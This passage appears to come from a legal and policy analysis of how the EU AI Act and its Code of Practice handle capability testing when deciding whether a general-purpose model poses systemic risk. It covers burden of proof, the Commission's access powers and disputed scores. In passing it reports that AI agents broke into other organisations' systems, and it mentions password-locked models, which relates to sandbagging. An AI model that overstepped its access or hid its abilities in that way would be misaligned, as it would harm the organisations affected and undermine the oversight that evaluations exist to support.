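A common standard would also remove a reward for weak testing. Providers have more reason to test badly before classification, when the rules are looser, because a bad test could free them from the obligations altogether, whereas after classification it risks breaching them.

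The Code seems to guard against this temptation in a comparison of its own. Signatories can skip some duties, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed a full assessment. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Signatories must run those benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which refers to the testing rules in Appendix 3, and allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for uncertainty. A low score can bring an exemption, as it would in classification, but the provider can't get that score by testing carelessly.

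Under another comparison in the Code, a model is exempt from the security rules if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The Code doesn't specify how to test either model for this comparison.

### The case against

A risk assessment and a parity finding have different purposes. Before releasing a model, a provider wants to know how much harm the model could do, so overestimating its abilities is usually the safer mistake. Classification compares the model with others, and an overestimate can impose duties on a company that should not have them. The requirement to match likely misusers makes little sense for a general mathematics benchmark, since misusers are not trying to score well on it. If Hacker and colleagues are right that classification requires systemic risk as well as high-impact capabilities, the misuse scenarios fit better in the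 risk assessment.

Another objection is cost, since a provider would have to run some of the most demanding tests in the Code to show that it isn't required to run them. Small and mid-sized companies can shorten their reports and ask the AI Office for support, but the Code doesn't lower its elicitation standard for them. Most companies that can train a model near the frontier can afford a month of testing. I find the objection more persuasive for a provider whose model is well behind the frontier and that only has to prove it.

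The most serious difficulty is that state-of-the-art elicitation doesn't produce comparable scores. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 72% of the time, and in 30 attempts about 96% of the time. OpenAI's limit of 12 attempts and Meta's of 30 could both be reasonable ways to look for dangerous abilities, but a regulator who compared the two results would partly be comparing the number of attempts allowed. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that Anthropic has warned that some of its scores are "not directly comparable" with METR's. The post's guess is that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, and it criticizes the company for not explaining the difference.

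Appendix 3.2 applies to a provider's tests of its own model, so it doesn't require the provider to test a competitor's model the same way. If the Commission applied the appendix only to the candidate, a well-elicited candidate could appear to lead a frontier model that is actually ahead.

### Would it bring in more than 15 providers?

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider a higher threshold, a quick way to contest classification, and criteria based on capability. They didn't discuss how elicitation would affect how many models would be classified.

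The effect depends on whether better elicitation helps the leading model more or less than the others. Suppose 40 companies each have one model. The best scores 80 under ordinary conditions, each of the others scores half a point less than the one above it, and a model within 5 points of the leader counts as matching it. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic shows how much could change:

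| Effect of stronger elicitation | Providers at the frontier, including the leader |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary conditions) | 11 |
| Every model gains 10 points | 11 |
| Every gap to the leader halves | 21 |
| Every gap to the leader grows by half | 7 |
| Every model except the leader gains 10 points | 31 |

Maximal elicitation could therefore leave the number within the chairs' range or raise it well above, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour either outcome. UK AISI thought it had slightly underestimated open-weight models because it hadn't looked for the prompts and software that suited them, which suggests that some gaps would shrink. But in Starace's experiment, the strongest of the three Anthropic models gained the most from planning scaffolds on the harder questions, so other gaps might grow. A regulator can avoid the largest increase in the table, which comes from testing the leader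 less thoroughly than the other models.

If the stricter rules applied to classification, more companies would have to run the tests than would end up in the class. If 40 providers were close enough to the frontier to need a careful comparison and 11 matched it, the other 29 would have paid for thorough testing that is meant only for models in the class. The chairs designed their standard for a much smaller group. A cheap fixed procedure could at least spare the providers that are far behind from thorough testing.

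### Which parts could carry over

When classifying models near the threshold, the Commission could apply the duty to minimise under-elicitation, including by checking for bugs and refusals. It could also apply the rule on expected use, which would support including a terminal when similar models normally have one. The requirement to match likely misusers should apply only to risk assessment. Any rules the Commission adopts should apply equally to the reference model, with the same limits on attempts, computation and fine-tuning.

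The Code's reporting rules would be useful too. Signatories must tell the AI Office how they elicited a model and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples from DeepSeek-R1's failed run would probably have included an answer that stopped halfway.

The Commission would have to make these changes outside the Code, because the Code covers compliance with Articles 53 and 55 but not classification under Article 51. Guidelines on Article 51 could also address companies that did not sign the Code, such as Meta and DeepSeek.

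## Who chooses the conditions, and who has to prove what?

Until the Commission issues guidance on elicitation for classification, test conditions are chosen case by case. A provider that challenges its classification chooses first, because it has to supply the evidence. The Commission can then ask questions, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to the model and run its own tests.

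### What a provider has to show

A provider whose model meets the compute threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the notification should give the estimated training computation to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and explain the estimate. The provider needs to report test results only if it wants to contest the classification.

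The guidelines narrow this duty for developers below the compute threshold, although the wording of Article 52 seems to cover them too. According to footnotes in the guidelines, the duty applies for now only when a model passes the threshold or when a developer heavily modifies a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A delegated act could add other triggers. The guidelines aren't binding, but a developer that did not report a small and very capable model could cite them in its defence.

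Article 52 lets the provider present its arguments "with its notification". Orrick points out that the notification deadline can fall before training is complete. The provider may then have only a plan or a partly trained model, so the Commission accepts forecasts.

A forecast also depends on test conditions. Suppose a provider has two smaller models, trained with 10^23 and 10^24 operations, that score 30 and 45 in a plain text window. Each tenfold increase in computation adds 15 points, so a straight line puts a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations at 64.5. With a good scaffold, the two smaller models score 32 and 50, and the line puts the larger model at 73.4. The scaffold adds at most 5 points to either tested model but about 9 to the forecast. Real scores don't follow a straight line for long, but the provider could still submit the lower forecast without misreporting any results.

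The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, which may be many months before release. A planned model's expected capabilities could match the frontier at that time, but the model could be behind by the time anyone can use it.

The Commission asks for whatever the provider knows about the model's capabilities, but the guidelines don't require the provider to disclose the prompt, scaffold, token limit or number of attempts behind a score. The closest item in their list of recommended information is "expected tool use", which concerns how people will use the model, not how the provider tested it. A provider could therefore submit a score of 60 without saying that it came from a bare prompt.

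The European Commission must reject arguments that aren't "sufficiently substantiated", and it could decide that an unexplained score fails that standard. It can also reverse a decision in the provider's favour if the information behind it was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. A provider would find it hard to defend leaving out a much higher score that it had obtained with a better scaffold.

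The provider bears the burden of proof, and the standard is high because its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider has an easier case for a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations than for one trained with 5 × 10^25. The Commission disregards the provider's safeguards when assessing these arguments.

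A challenge doesn't suspend the extra duties, so a provider can't delay them by submitting a weak one. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends a draft decision, and the provider can see its file and reply. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider.

Article 52 gives a right to request reassessment after six months only to providers whose models the Commission itself designated under the criteria in Annex XIII. A provider that notified the Commission and lost its challenge has no equivalent right, although it can still send new evidence. Its original choice of test conditions could therefore have lasting effects.

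### What the Commission can ask to see

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. Independent experts may carry out the tests. The Commission can request access to the model and fine a provider that refuses.

The practical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The regulation lists several kinds of access but doesn't explain what testers would do with each, so the uses below are inferences from how testers normally work.

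| Access listed in the regulation | What a tester could do with it |
|---|---|
| Application programming interfaces (APIs) | Change prompts, repeat attempts, and connect the model to the tester's own tools and scaffold |
| Internal access | Test versions that customers can't use, such as a helpful-only variant or one without filters |
| Source code | Read and rerun the provider's test software, and look for faults such as a low token limit |
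| Model weights | Fine-tune the model, undo its refusal training, and run it without filters or routing |
| Hosting infrastructure | Run long tasks and many attempts at full speed, and confirm which model is answering |
| Inspecting and modifying the system state during use | See hidden prompts and rerouting, return to an earlier step and try again, and perhaps adjust the model's internal activity |

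The list isn't exhaustive, and access may include everything that the provider's own employees have.

A tester can do much more with a model's weights than with an ordinary API. With an API, filters like Claude Fable 5's may stay on, and the tester can fine-tune the model only if the provider offers that service. A tester who has the weights avoids both limits and can use the methods that worked best on password-locked models.

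The joint assessment of Kimi K3 showed that slow or restricted hosting can also spoil a test. Under the regulation, the Commission can set minimum requirements for speed and throughput, and the provider must ensure that no technical constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

The Commission can also require the provider to disable logging of the tests, as far as necessary to keep them confidential. Otherwise the provider could read secret test questions and train its next model on them.

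Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes an earlier draft of the regulation, which differed from the final text in a few ways:

- The draft would have let the Commission require providers to "disable and remove" logging measures. The final text mentions only disabling them.
- Providers would have had to give access in a "timely and effective manner". They must now do so without undue delay and within the time limit in the Commission's decision.
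- A provider facing a fine would have had at least 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings. It now has at least 21.

These changes help providers a little, mainly by giving them more time and clearer deadlines. The kinds of access are essentially the same in both versions.

The regulation covers access in detail but contains almost nothing about test conditions. Access must suit the evaluation's objectives, and the Commission must give its reasons for requesting it. However, the Commission doesn't have to announce its prompts, scaffold, attempt limit or fine-tuning budget, and it doesn't have to test a reference model under the same conditions. Providers can object to an expert who lacks the required independence or expertise, but have no corresponding right to object to the expert's methods before the test.

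### Can the Commission test a model whose class is in dispute?

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model for two purposes. It may check whether a provider is complying with its obligations if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also investigate the systemic risks of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. If it is unclear whether a model belongs to that class, evaluating it to find out doesn't fit easily under either purpose.

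On a narrow reading, the Commission cannot use Article 92 to find out whether a model belongs in the class. A provider outside the class has no Article 55 duties for the AI Office to check, and Article 92's second purpose covers only models already in the class. The rules on alerts from the scientific panel support this reading. Article 90 lets the panel warn the AI Office either that a model poses a concrete risk or that it meets the conditions for classification. Article 92 mentions only alerts about a concrete risk, and the legislators may have left out the other kind deliberately.

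The broad reading relies on the second paragraph of Article 90. After either kind of alert, the Commission may use "the powers laid down in this Section" to assess the matter, and Article 92 is in that section. If the panel suspects that a model has reached the frontier, testing it is the obvious way to find out. The European Commission's *Recital 163* also provides for alerts that lead to investigations when the panel suspects that a model meets the classification criteria. And Article 92 uses the words "in particular" before it mentions alerts, which suggests that the alerts it mentions are only an example.

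The compliance purpose may be wider than it first appears, because it covers obligations anywhere in the Act, including the duty to notify. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 164* and *Recital 162*, respectively, the AI Office should be able to investigate possible infringements by conducting evaluations, and to do so on its own initiative. If a provider may have wrongly failed to notify the Commission, the AI Office has to establish what the provider's model can do. But the Commission's footnotes weaken this argument. If only computation and heavy modification trigger the duty, a provider whose original model stayed under the threshold has broken no rule by not notifying.

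The broad reading is more convincing after an alert, because Article 90 covers that case almost explicitly. An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel, according to Springlex (2025), a site that reproduces EU laws. Without an alert, the narrow reading is quite convincing for a model below the threshold.

The dispute matters less for a provider whose model is above the threshold, because the model stays in the class while the Commission considers the provider's challenge. The provider has to prove its case, so the Commission may not need to test the model. If the challenge succeeds, however, the model leaves the class, and the legal doubt returns if the Commission later wants to test it.

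The Commission can also test many models without using Article 92. It can download open weights, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or pay for API access like any other customer. The legal doubt is therefore most serious for closed models with strong filters.

A parity finding also requires a score for the reference model, and Article 92 seems poorly suited to obtaining one. The Commission might not suspect that model's provider of anything, and it would want access only to make a comparison, not to investigate the model's risks. Since the request must state its purpose, the provider could object that Article 92 doesn't cover comparisons. After an alert, the Commission could answer that Article 90 lets it use its powers to assess the matter, without expressly limiting them to the model named in the alert. Without access under Article 92, it might have to rely on published scores or an ordinary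 API, and then the two models might not be tested under the same conditions.

It is also unclear whether the Commission can test unfinished models. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese news site, argues that the Act's duties for general-purpose models may not apply before a model reaches the market, because the definition excludes models still in development. On that view, the Commission could receive a forecast for an unfinished model but have no power to test it. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise, because they count the main training run as part of the model's lifecycle. But Orrick found that they do not significantly explain which duties apply during development.

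### The first months of enforcement

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so the AI Office must have had some working view of which models were in that class, probably from notifications.

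TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers. Some concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed that this was the first use of the new powers. It does not quote her naming any companies.

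Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, explains that the two companies received requests after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. In October, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. That finding doesn't yet satisfy the condition for a compliance evaluation under Article 92, which requires the information obtained through formal requests to be insufficient.

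None of these reports mentions a question about whether a model matches the frontier, or a demand for access to a model. The powers that matter most for elicitation have apparently not been used yet.

Staffing may limit how often the AI Office can use them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the evaluation unit had 36 people. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office as significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation by the organisation Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

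As a rough estimate, comparing a candidate with one reference model would take 160 person-days if four people spent 20 business days testing each model, the minimum period the Code of Practice suggests for most risks. If 12 of the 36 staff were testers and each spent 220 days a year only on this work, they could complete about 16 comparisons a year. That might be enough for the disputed cases near the frontier, but probably not for every provider if tens of models cross the threshold. Reusing results for the same reference model would save almost half the work, as long as the test conditions stayed the same.

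Outside experts could help, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The regulation may reduce the number further, because the Commission must consider any contracts an expert has had with AI model providers over at least the previous 12 months when it judges the expert's independence. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, but the people who know best how to elicit a frontier model's capabilities have often worked for the company that made it.

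The AI Office is also developing a system to score the evaluators that providers hire. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposed system. The system would assess evaluators' knowledge, testing skills and freedom from financial, managerial or operational influence by the provider.

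Another workshop, in January 2027, will consider embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators work with a provider over an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes "employee-like access" to the provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents. The AI Office is asking experts how much access evaluators should have, how much they should be able to publish, and how to resolve disputes about the scope of their work.

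Embedded evaluators could discover that a provider has a much better scaffold than the one it used for its official tests. However, their work concerns the risks of models already in the class. It could produce better scores for reference models, but it wouldn't necessarily help with a candidate whose provider denies that it belongs in the class.

### When the two sides get different scores

The Act, the guidelines and the implementing regulation contain no rule for deciding between conflicting test results. Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed one that would resolve such conflicts in the authority's favour.

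The burden of proof would therefore often decide the case. In the earlier example, the candidate was 10 points behind the frontier model under default settings but only 2 points behind when skilled testers worked to get the best performance from both. If the provider of a model above the compute threshold submitted the first comparison and the Commission obtained the second, the provider would probably lose, because a gap that shrinks this much with better elicitation doesn't manifestly call the presumption into question.

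If the model is below the threshold, the Commission would have to justify designating it. The provider could argue that default settings were at least as appropriate, and the Commission would need to explain why its conditions were better. The Commission might still succeed, especially if the result held up under several scaffolds. But the same four scores could lead to opposite decisions about two models that differ only in how much computation their developers used.

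To contest the Commission's score, a provider needs to know how the Commission obtained it. If logging was off during the test, the provider has no record of its own. Under the guidelines, the Commission will give the provider access to the file before rejecting a challenge, but they don't specify whether this access covers prompts, transcripts and code.

The rules are more detailed when the Commission is considering a fine, for example because a provider failed to notify it of a model. The provider can then submit up to 50 pages of observations and attach supporting evidence, such as its own test records, as annexes. It also receives the documents the Commission mentions in its preliminary findings, with business secrets removed.

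Those secrets could include another company's results, since judging parity means comparing two models. The regulation allows a limited number of outside lawyers and technical experts working for the provider to see unredacted documents under strict conditions. These advisers may be the only people on the provider's side who can check how the Commission tested both models. But the right of access excludes the Commission's internal documents, and it isn't clear whether test transcripts would count as internal.

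The two sides could settle some disagreements before the AI Office requests access, because the Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal testing. They could use it to exchange settings and run each other's tests. If the provider also got 78 with the Commission's scaffold, they would agree on the score and could focus on whether the scaffold was a fair choice.

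If the provider still disagreed with the Commission, it could challenge the decision in the EU courts. Judges usually allow the Commission some discretion in complex technical assessments, but they check whether it relied on accurate facts and gave adequate reasons. So the Commission would need a clear record of the conditions under which it tested each model.
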